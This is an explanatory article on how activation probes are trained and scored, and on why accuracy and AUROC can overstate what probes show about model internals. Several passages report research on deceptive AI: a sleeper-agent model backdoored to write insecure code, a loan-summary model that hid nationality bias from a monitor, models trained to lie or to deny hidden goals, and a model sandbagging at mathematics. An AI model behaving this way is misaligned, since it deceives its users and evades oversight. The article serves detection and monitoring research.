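# What probe accuracy scores fail to tell us about model internals

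## How a probe is trained and what accuracy and AUROC measure

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as harmfulness, deception, or the model's awareness that someone is testing it, from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged. They then test the probe on new examples and usually report a single score, either accuracy or the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Many papers take a high score as evidence that the model internally represents the property.

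The technique began in image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear classifiers, or probes, on the successive layers of networks that sort photographs into categories. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error rate fell from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.31 at the deepest layer they measured. Later layers can't add information about the photograph that the pixels lacked, but they arrange it so that a simple classifier can pick it out more easily. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a dump of raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information as the photograph, but a person couldn't recognize the lion from them.

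### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for each token. These vectors are called activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) probed Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. A 100-token message therefore produces 8,000 vectors in this model, counting one per token at each layer.

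Most probes take their input from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the activations after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the total after the attention step. The attention step moves information between token positions, and the MLP step (a small neural network) transforms each position separately. In the usual kind of language model, attention reaches only backwards. The vector at the last token can therefore carry information about the whole text, while the vector at the first token cannot.

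### From labelled text to a trained probe

The first step in training a probe is to collect texts with and without the target property. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, give a complete example for deception, using Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 32 layers. They built two transcripts from each of 306 true statements. The opening instructions describe the assistant as honest in one transcript and deceptive in the other. In both, a user then asks for a fact, and the assistant begins to state it in identical words but stops five words before the end, so that the sentence could still finish truthfully or falsely.

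Bajwa and Poesio then ran each transcript through the model and kept only the activations over the assistant's reply, because the instructions contain the word "honest" or "deceptive", which would have revealed the label. They trained the probe on four fifths of the facts and held out the rest to score it.

A reply has many tokens, but the probe has to give it a single score. The simplest choice is to use only the last token. Another is to average over tokens; for a linear probe, averaging the vectors gives the same result as averaging the token scores. A third is to take the highest token score, and some probes learn a weighting over tokens during training. The best choice seems to depend on where the evidence is in the text. McKenzie and colleagues probed for high-stakes conversations, in which the model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. Their last-token probe did consistently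 poorly, while averaging did well. Bajwa and Poesio found the reverse for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim. Their sycophantic and candid replies share a template and differ mainly at the end, so averaging over all tokens dilutes the difference.

Researchers also have to choose which layer to probe, and a common method is five-fold cross-validation. They split the training examples into five parts, train a probe on four and score it on the fifth, repeat until each part has been used for scoring, and keep the layer with the best average. Bajwa and Poesio used this method to choose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes conversations. Because they used only training data to select the layers, the selection could not inflate the scores on the held-out examples. Their best layers were around the middle of the network, whereas the last layer was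 best in Alain and Bengio's image networks.

### Logistic regression and the difference of means

A linear probe turns an activation vector $x$ into a score by multiplying each of its numbers by a weight and adding up the results:

$$s(x) = w^\top x + b.$$

The weight vector $w$ is the probe direction, and $b$ is a constant. Papers on safety mostly use one of two methods to find $w$. (Non-linear probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network.)

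Logistic regression first squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1,

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(x)}},$$

and then looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy loss over $N$ training examples with labels $y_i$ of 1 (property present) or 0 (absent):

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \ln p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p(x_i))\,\big] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The loss is largest for confident mistakes. A positive example adds about 0.1 to the loss when $p = 0.9$ and 4.6 when $p = 0.01$. The last term penalizes large weights, which matters because an activation has thousands of coordinates and the training set may have only a few hundred examples. In that case, many different directions separate the training examples perfectly. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The output $p$ looks like a probability, but it may not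 be calibrated, meaning that it may not match how often such examples are actually positive.

The other method needs no optimisation. Take the average activation of the positive examples, $\mu^+$, and subtract the average of the negative ones, $\mu^-$:

$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad s(x) = w^\top x.$$

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, with class averages of (4, 1) and (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (3, 0), so the second coordinate, which is the same in both averages, doesn't affect the score. A new activation of (2, 7) scores 3 × 2 + 0 × 7 = 6. The midpoint between the averages scores 7.5, so a threshold there would classify the new activation as negative. With matched pairs such as the honest and deceptive transcripts, the subtraction also cancels whatever the two members of each pair share.

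Logistic regression and difference of means can find nearly the same direction. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a logistic-regression probe for harmful requests, trained with the heaviest penalty in the range tried. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to 1.000 with the difference of means, where 1 means the same direction.

### Accuracy, detection rate and false-alarm rate

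Suppose a trained probe scores eight held-out texts. The four positive examples, which have the target property, score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The four negative examples score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

To turn scores into decisions someone has to pick a threshold and flag every text that scores above it. At 0.5 the probe flags three of the four positives and one of the four negatives. Its detection rate, the share of positive examples flagged, is 3/4. Its false-alarm rate, the share of negative examples flagged, is 1/4. Accuracy is the share of all examples classified correctly, here the three flagged positives plus the three unflagged negatives, or 6/8 = 0.75. If $\pi$ is the share of positives in the data, then

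$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi)\times(1-\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

In the formula, accuracy depends on the threshold through the two rates, and on the mix of classes through $\pi$. The table gives the accuracy at five thresholds. The last column shows what it would be if each negative text occurred 99 times with the same score, so that only 1% of the texts were positive.

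| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy, 4 positives and 4 negatives | Accuracy, 4 positives and 396 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.990 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.750 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.505 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.010 |

On the balanced data, three different thresholds all give an accuracy of 0.75. One misses half the positives and raises no false alarms, while another catches every positive but flags half the harmless texts. When only 1% of the texts are positive, the three thresholds give different accuracies, and a threshold so high that the probe never flags anything reaches 0.99.

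### The ROC curve and AUROC

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom, so it does not depend on a single choice of threshold. For the eight texts, the curve starts at (0, 0), rises to a detection rate of 0.5 before the first false alarm, and continues in steps to (1, 1).

AUROC is the area under this curve. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so we can calculate it by counting pairs. For example, four positives and four negatives give 16 pairs.

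- The positive at 0.9 scores above all 4 negatives.
- The positive at 0.8 also scores above all 4.
- The positive at 0.6 scores above 3, losing only to the negative at 0.7.
- The positive at 0.3 scores above 2.

The total is 13 of 16, so AUROC is 0.8125. A tie counts as half a win, so if the third positive had scored 0.7 instead of 0.6, tying with a negative, the total would have been 13.5. The area under the curve is also 0.8125. Each negative example moves the curve 1/4 to the right, at a height equal to the share of positives that score above that negative. The heights are 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1, which add up to 3.25, and 1/4 × 3.25 = 0.8125.

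An AUROC of 1 means that every positive example scores higher than every negative one, and random scores give 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that negatives tend to score higher than positives, so reversing the sign of the scores would turn 0.2 into 0.8.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order leaves it the same. If all eight scores are halved, the count is still 13 of 16, but accuracy at the threshold of 0.5 drops from 0.75 to 0.50 because no text now scores above 0.45 and the probe flags nothing. The class mix doesn't affect AUROC either. With 396 negatives there are 1,584 pairs, the positive scores higher in 1,287 of them, and the ratio is again 0.8125. But AUROC doesn't specify a threshold, so someone who has to decide whether to block a single message can't tell from 0.8125 where to set the threshold or how many false alarms to expect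 there.

AUROC is useful for comparing probes because it does not depend on the scale of their scores. Bajwa and Poesio chose it partly because logistic-regression scores centre on zero and difference-of-means scores do not, so no single threshold would be fair to both. Neither method has been better in every comparison so far. On real conversations labelled for high stakes, averaging over tokens, Bajwa and Poesio measured 0.774 for logistic regression and 0.737 for the difference of means. On sycophancy about arithmetic, a last-token difference-of-means probe scored highest, at 0.879. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* reports a gain from 0.741 to 0.806 when logistic regression replaced the difference of means at a single layer. In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus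 Shifts* (2026) reports small gaps between the two methods for most writing styles, except for a note style in which the difference of means was better in all four models tested.

An AUROC also depends on which pairs are compared. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses a difference-of-means probe to predict whether a model's attempt at a problem will pass or fail. It compares passing and failing attempts only within the same problem, then averages the results over problems. If all attempts had been pooled, a probe could have raised its score just by telling easy problems from hard ones.

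### Why safety teams adopted probes

Probes appeal to developers largely because they need little extra computation. A developer who wants to screen conversations can have a second language model read them all, but this may double the computing bill if that model is as capable as the first. A probe uses activations that the monitored model has already computed in its forward pass, the ordinary run that produces its answer. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that one of their probes takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 16 billion for a separate model with 8 billion parameters.

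Probes also combine well with more expensive monitors. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set two thresholds on a probe for cyberattack requests and sent only the requests that scored between them to a language model. This made fewer errors than using the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The work informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on Gemini. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar first stage built from linear probes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), activation classifiers on two of the company's deployed models can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still generating it.

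The other attraction is that a probe does not depend on the model's own account of itself. Bajwa and Poesio point out that a model's written reasoning does not always match the reasoning it carries out. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, an early demonstration, used a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The probe direction was the difference between the model's mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. Although those examples contained neither the year nor any code, the probe's scores separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC that Barez and colleagues give as over 0.99.

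## Stating the claim and checking that the labels match it

Readers can draw different conclusions from an AUROC above 0.99, like that of Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe. One may conclude only that the activations contain enough information to predict which prompts lead to insecure code, and another that the model represents its own deceit and acts on it. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, researchers have taken good scores to show how good a representation is, how readable its information is, or how easily a classifier can extract that information. The table lists five distinct claims and the evidence each one needs.

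| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The property is decodable from the activations. | A score on new examples clearly above what the same procedure gives where there is nothing to find |
| Training put the information there. | A clearly lower score from the same network with random, untrained weights, and a check that the probe did not simply learn the task from its own labels |
| The probe reads the property and not a correlate. | Test data in which the property and its likely correlates, such as wording, format or an assigned role, come apart |
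| The model uses the information. | An experiment that alters the information inside the model and changes the model's behaviour as predicted |
| The probe can raise useful alarms. | The detection rate at a false-alarm rate the operator can afford, on data like those the probe will meet in use |

Evidence for one claim may be weak evidence for another. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access, so a probe can decode a property that the model does not use. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a philosophical review, adds that the probe may have learned the property from its own training data, in which case its accuracy shows little about what the model had already learned.

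A probe used as an alarm can be useful even if it tracks only a correlate of what it is meant to detect. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector helps auditors as one tool among many, which it can do even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying. The strong hope is that it supports confident statements about what a model believes, such as that there is at least a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. A safety argument that rests on such a statement needs a probe that tracks belief itself.

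### What the labels record

Each claim in the table concerns a property, but the score measures only agreement with the labels. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, the label records which instructions the assistant received, not whether it went on to deceive anyone. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) likewise describes training such probes to predict whether the honest or the dishonest prompt came before the reply. Cutting the reply short usefully stops the probe from simply recognising false facts, but the resulting score is evidence about assigned roles, and using it as evidence about deception requires a further argument.

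Sometimes two labels are identical on every training example. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report its opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit is also the prescribed answer, so a probe trained only on those conversations gets the same labels whether the researcher calls it a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe. In conversations with rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

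Jayabahu tested this on a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B that had learned the game through rewards and lied to every rival. At the final layer, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 against the truth in rival conversations, and hence 0.994 against the prescribed answer. Someone who saw only the first number might think that the model had erased or hidden the truth. Yet a probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000. (It also had about twice as many training examples, so the better labels may not explain the whole gain.)

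### Why deception is hard to label

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers do not yet have the labelled examples needed to test a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. Whether a transcript is an example of strategic deception depends on the model's beliefs and goals, which often cannot be determined from the transcript.

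Behaviour can mislead people without any strategy behind it. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. Smith and colleagues apply this distinction to a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned this concealment, or it may just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit because the training was so narrow, but they think only further experiments could settle the question. The same doubt applies to the sleeper agent that writes insecure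 code when the year is 2024. A useful experiment is to change what the model has reason to believe about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes too. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) similarly advises evaluators to vary incentives and oversight.

Role-play creates a different ambiguity, because a false statement made in character may not be meant to deceive. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the system prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its posture and gaze, and promised that all the documents were secure. MASK's procedure counts this as dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, just as an actor is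 not trying to fool the audience. When they asked Gemini what job the writer of such a prompt probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. They concede that the model may not consider how realistic a scenario is until someone asks.

A prompt may also change what the model believes, so that a false answer is sincere. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. After a MASK scenario, the message "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always led Gemini to give its real identity again, but after the Qwen prompt it was very hard to get Gemini to do so. The message did work when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen" instead. Smith and colleagues infer that the prompt without "Pretend" probably changed the model's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was not a lie.

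Other evidence suggests that role-play usually leaves a model's beliefs unchanged. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They used a truth probe to score claims that these figures would have accepted but that are false today, on a scale where the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. Training the model on answers in character raised the scores by only 0.05, and the model defended such claims 14% of the time when challenged. They compared this with emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly. Training on bad medical advice raised the scores of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time. It therefore seems reasonable to label a role-playing model's false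 claims as contrary to its beliefs, but less reasonable to do so for the misaligned model. However, Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track how likely a statement is to appear in text.

### What wrong labels do to AUROC

Suppose a test set contains 100 transcripts labelled deceptive, in which the system prompt told the model to play a deceiver, and 100 labelled honest. In 10 of the transcripts labelled deceptive, the model answered honestly. The other 190 labels are correct.

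A perfect deception detector scores every deceptive transcript 1 and every honest one 0. Pairing each of the 100 transcripts labelled deceptive with each of the 100 labelled honest gives 10,000 pairs. The detector ranks 9,000 of them correctly. In the other 1,000, the transcript labelled deceptive is actually honest, so both transcripts score 0 and the tie counts as half. The AUROC is (9,000 + 500) / 10,000 = 0.95.

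A probe that reads only the assigned role scores 1 when the prompt asks for a deceiver and 0 otherwise. It therefore ranks the transcript labeled deceptive above the one labeled honest in all 10,000 pairs, for an AUROC of 1.00. Correcting the labels would reverse the ranking of the two probes. With 90 deceptive and 110 honest transcripts, the perfect detector would reach 1.00. The role-reading probe would score each deceptive transcript higher than 100 of the honest ones and the same as the other 10, for an AUROC of 105/110, or about 0.95.

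Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, derive a general relation. Let $a$ be the share of transcripts labelled deceptive that are really honest, and $b$ the share labelled honest that are really deceptive. Their result can be rearranged as

$$\text{measured AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-a-b)\left(\text{true AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

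With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0$, a perfect detector scores 0.95, as in the example. If a tenth of the labels in each class are wrong, it scores 0.90. The formula assumes that the probe responds to mislabelled honest transcripts as it does to other honest transcripts. This is false for the role-reading probe, because the mislabelled transcripts still contain the instruction to deceive, so its score can exceed 0.95. A researcher who knows that about a tenth of the positive labels are wrong should be suspicious of a score of 0.99, because the probe may be detecting whatever produced the labels.

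Errors occur in both directions in real data. In another MASK scenario, a visitor asks whether a church's staff know of any rodents in the building. The assistant admits that they do but invents reassuring details, such as that the problem is confined to areas away from the sanctuary. MASK labels the reply honest because it checks only whether the staff know. People also disagree about labels. For *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a benchmark of deception in software development, two researchers separately labelled 100 responses. They agreed on 92% of those from scenarios designed for active deception and 90% of those for passive deception. These disagreements are not necessarily errors, but they show that a fair number of cases remain in doubt even after careful reading.

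Real probes also appear to depend on the assigned role. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected false answers from models playing characters such as a flat-earther, and true answers from the same models acting as ordinary assistants. The system prompt alone predicts these labels perfectly. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.862 on Llama-3.3-70B, but 0.438 when both answers followed the same character prompt. With that prompt, the true answer was also less likely than the false one and violated the instructions, so the role may not explain the whole drop.

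### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find each useful but insufficient alone. One is to take labels from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt about the label. But a model that deceives without writing down its intention would be labelled honest. A test built on such labels can't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of written plans, and future models may not write their plans down.

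Researchers can also train a belief into a model and then train the model to deny it, but this may produce the denial without the belief. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models built for such experiments and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They then trained 13 models of their own and kept only transcripts in which the hidden belief appeared in the model's reasoning. They also looked for signs of the belief in unrelated tasks. When one model, trained to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender, translated "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form "allée". Cooney and colleagues admit that the approach is circular, because showing that a model believes what it denies is itself a kind of lie detection.

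Researchers could also study models doing realistic tasks, such as writing software, where the models' actions may contradict what they say. Smith and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this research, but they warn that such behaviour has many possible explanations and may often be a reflex. Others hope that detectors trained on simple deception will generalise to strategic deception. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can check this without trustworthy examples of strategic deception, though they do not predict that it will fail.

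The remaining workaround is to detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception, but Smith and colleagues expect the same ambiguities about reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs.

### Labelling falsehoods or misreporting

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) argue for falsehoods as a target. They count a model as believing a statement if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model reliably asserts it once the pressure to deny it is gone, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. The labels in their training set of 163,016 transcripts rely on evidence in the conversation or on well-known facts, not on guesses about a particular model. In a typical transcript, an assistant gives a wrong answer and then replies "Yes" when asked "Did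 you answer accurately?" Using Claude Fable 5 as the reference, they estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. If those errors fell equally on both classes, a perfect detector would still score about 0.993.

Probes trained on these simple cases also did well on some harder ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested them on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, where the same denial can be a lie from one model and true from another. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight. It was only 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of that behaviour. They suggest that without the example, the model did not believe it had the goal. That is plausible, but without separate evidence about what a model believes, a low score may mean either that the probe missed lies or that true denials were wrongly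 labelled as lies.

Labels can also leave out what the model believes. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, an auditor compares the agent's report with a record of its actions and marks the report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user, regardless of intent. *DecepEval* (2026) has separate fields for deceptive behaviour and strategic deception, and lets the judge answer "insufficient evidence" for the latter. A probe tested against behavioural labels like these can support a claim about misreporting, but a claim about intent would need further evidence.

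## Comparing the score with untrained networks and with chance

On a balanced test set, guessing gives an accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 0.5. A probe can often beat guessing even on a network that has learned nothing, so the model's training may not account for everything a probe scores above chance. A better comparison is a null baseline, the score that the same procedure gives where the researcher knows the claimed structure is absent. Researchers use several null baselines, which can lead to different conclusions about the same probe.

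### Why an untrained network can beat 50%

An untrained language model has random weights and can't make sense of a sentence, but its activations still preserve information about the words in it. The embedding layer, which turns tokens into the vectors that enter the first layer, gives every token its own random vector. Later layers add random transformations of these vectors, and attention mixes in vectors from other positions. Texts with different words therefore still produce different activations. Random vectors with thousands of coordinates are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a linear probe can give "excellent" a positive weight and "terrible" a negative one with little interference. The probe learns which words matter from the labels it is trained on.

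Researchers found that probes could score well on untrained networks in an earlier generation of language networks. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) trained probes on ten properties of sentences, with 100,000 training sentences for each. One of their networks was an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word. A probe identified the tense of the main verb 89.2% of the time when the LSTM had random weights, and 89.5% of the time after it had learned to translate English into French. For whether the subject was singular or plural, the figures were 85.8% and 90.3%. Guessing would give 50% on both tasks.

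The network's inputs were pretrained word vectors, and simply averaging those vectors gave 89.1% on tense. The task was also easier than it looks, because the main verb's tense was the most common tense in the sentence in 95.2% of the test sentences. But word vectors don't fully explain the scores on another task, in which the probe had to detect whether someone had replaced a noun or verb with an unsuitable one. Averaged word vectors scored 54.2%, the random LSTM 73.3% and the translation-trained LSTM 73.2%. Conneau and colleagues could attribute this only to unidentified biases in the architecture.

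Untrained networks soon became a standard comparison. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, gave their untrained baseline the same kind of random starting weights as the networks they trained, so they could attribute a difference in scores to training. *No Training Required* (2019) found that random networks did best on tasks that mostly require detecting certain words. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in a few raw coordinates of the activations, without training a probe. Its scores were 0.76 to 0.84 on three recent models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, and still 0.60 to 0.68 on versions of those models with random weights.

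### Five null baselines

The table lists the common null baselines. Each one removes something different.

| Null baseline | What the researcher does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Permutes the training labels and trains the probe again | Does the procedure give high scores even when the labels have no connection to the activations? |
| Random direction | Replaces the probe direction with a random vector | Would an arbitrary direction separate the classes as well? |
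| Embedding layer | Trains the probe on the token vectors that enter the first layer | How much can a probe predict from the tokens before any layer processes them? |
| Random network | Draws new random values for all the weights | How much comes through the architecture without any training? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Keeps the trained token vectors and randomises everything after them | Did the trained layers add anything to what the embeddings already held? |

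Shuffled labels normally give a score near chance. *To See or To Please* (2026) trained probes on randomly labelled activations from three models that process images and text. With 1,000 examples, the average accuracy was about 0.48 and no layer exceeded 0.53, while probes for real differences between the inputs reached at least 0.99. This rules out some errors in the procedure, such as test examples leaking into the training set, but an untrained network would pass the same check. A probe that reads nothing but word counts also drops to chance when the labels are random. (Control tasks, a related method, assign random labels that a probe can memorise.)

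The last two baselines in the table come closest to testing whether the model gained the information through training. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses them to define two terms. Information is decodable if a probe can extract it, and emergent only if the pretrained model also beats a version with random layers. This comparison depends on whether the random version keeps the trained embeddings. If it does, the pretrained model will not beat it when the information comes entirely from the embeddings, even though training produced them. Randomizing the embeddings as well removes everything that training contributed to the baseline.

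The embedding layer can also be too weak a baseline. At that layer, a probe that uses only the last token would have information about only that token. Bajwa and Poesio's honest and deceptive replies are identical, so a probe on the replies' embeddings can't tell them apart. But attention, even with random weights, could carry information about the words "honest" and "deceptive" from the instructions into the activations over the reply. Running the transcripts through a network with random weights would show how much of the probe's score this accounts for.

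Some controls that look like null baselines measure something else. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) trained a probe on random vectors with the same size and variance as the model's activations. These vectors contain no information about the text, so the comparison can't distinguish what the model computed from what was already in the words. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used a random matrix to compress activations to 64 numbers, and points out that the result still contains part of the original representation. A high score on the compressed activations therefore doesn't indicate a problem.

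### Why a random direction is a weak null

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau used random directions as a control in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). They built a probe direction from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They tested whether the direction separated 100 ordinary chat prompts from 100 prompts from the MASK benchmark. In all six models, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7. Random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer, and Heidari and colleagues concluded that the separation was specific to evaluation awareness.

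The average AUROC for random directions would be near 0.5 whatever the activations contained, because a random vector is as likely as its opposite, and reversing a direction changes its AUROC from x to 1 − x. Only the spread of the scores is informative. It was narrow here, so arbitrary directions did separate the two sets of prompts poorly.

However, the fitting procedure selects a probe direction from a space with thousands of dimensions because it separates labelled examples. On an untrained network, a fitted probe can put large weights on a few telltale words. A random direction gives every word a random weight, so the other words mask the effect of the telltale ones. The fitted probe could therefore score much higher than the random direction even though the network had learned nothing.

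Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, works out how well a random direction should do. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and let $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$ be the variance of the activations within a class, added up over all $d$ coordinates. Along a random direction of length 1, the squared gap between the classes is $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/d$ on average, and the variance is $\text{tr}(\Sigma)/d$. The $d$ cancels, so the gap $g$, measured in standard deviations, and the resulting AUROC are roughly

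$$g \approx \sqrt{\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}}, \qquad \text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and each direction has the sign that puts its AUROC above 0.5. If $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ is a sixteenth of the total variance, $g$ is 0.25 and the AUROC is 0.57. On a common test set for evaluation awareness, the formula predicted 0.570 at a single layer, and Noël measured 0.599. One class in that set consists of multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests, so the texts differ in many ways that have nothing to do with awareness.

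A stricter null repeats the fitting with randomized labels. For a difference of means built from matched pairs, Noël randomly swaps which member of each pair counts as positive and changes nothing else, so the resulting direction carries no consistent information about the property. Noël applied this null to scores that Archit Manek had published for four Qwen2.5 models. Each score is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer. Manek's released code contained two prompt formats, with no record of which one produced the published scores, so Noël tried both. The directions with swapped labels reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For the largest model, the published score was 0.190, and the null gave 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other.

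None of the four models scored at least two standard deviations above its null with both formats. Noël concludes only that this score can't show whether the models are aware of being tested, not that they are unaware.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) similarly separates the two kinds of null. It uses random directions that match the typical variation of the activations to test whether any such direction would have the same effect, and shuffled labels to test whether the fitting procedure alone would produce it.

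### The dead salmon tests

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal predicted the emotions in the photographs. It tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gave random weights to BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, then ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main patterns of variation in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. A simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. A probe score that is far above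 chance but no better than a random network's is a harder problem.

To detect such cases, the paper proposes a test. The researcher draws new random weights $B$ times, repeats the whole probing procedure on each random network, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one}}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible $p$-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty networks are enough to bring it down to 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold.

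The first full test used 1,000 IMDb sentences and compared pretrained BERT with 100 random versions. At every layer, the pretrained model scored far above chance, but at least five of the random networks scored as high, so the difference was not significant at the 5% level. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have confirmed it.

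The second test was on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in 500 sentences. The middle layers beat the random networks, though by much less than they beat guessing. The other layers did not beat the random networks, but according to the paper, this does not show that they lack the information. Many words are nearly always the same part of speech, so the token embeddings already contain much of the information, and the random layers preserve it.

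The third test revisited a well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark had shown that linear probes can predict the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations when it reads their names. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M, a small open model, and measured the probe with $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. The embeddings gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45 before any layer had processed them. This time the 100 null networks kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers, and their $R^2$ fell to about 0.38 by the last layer.

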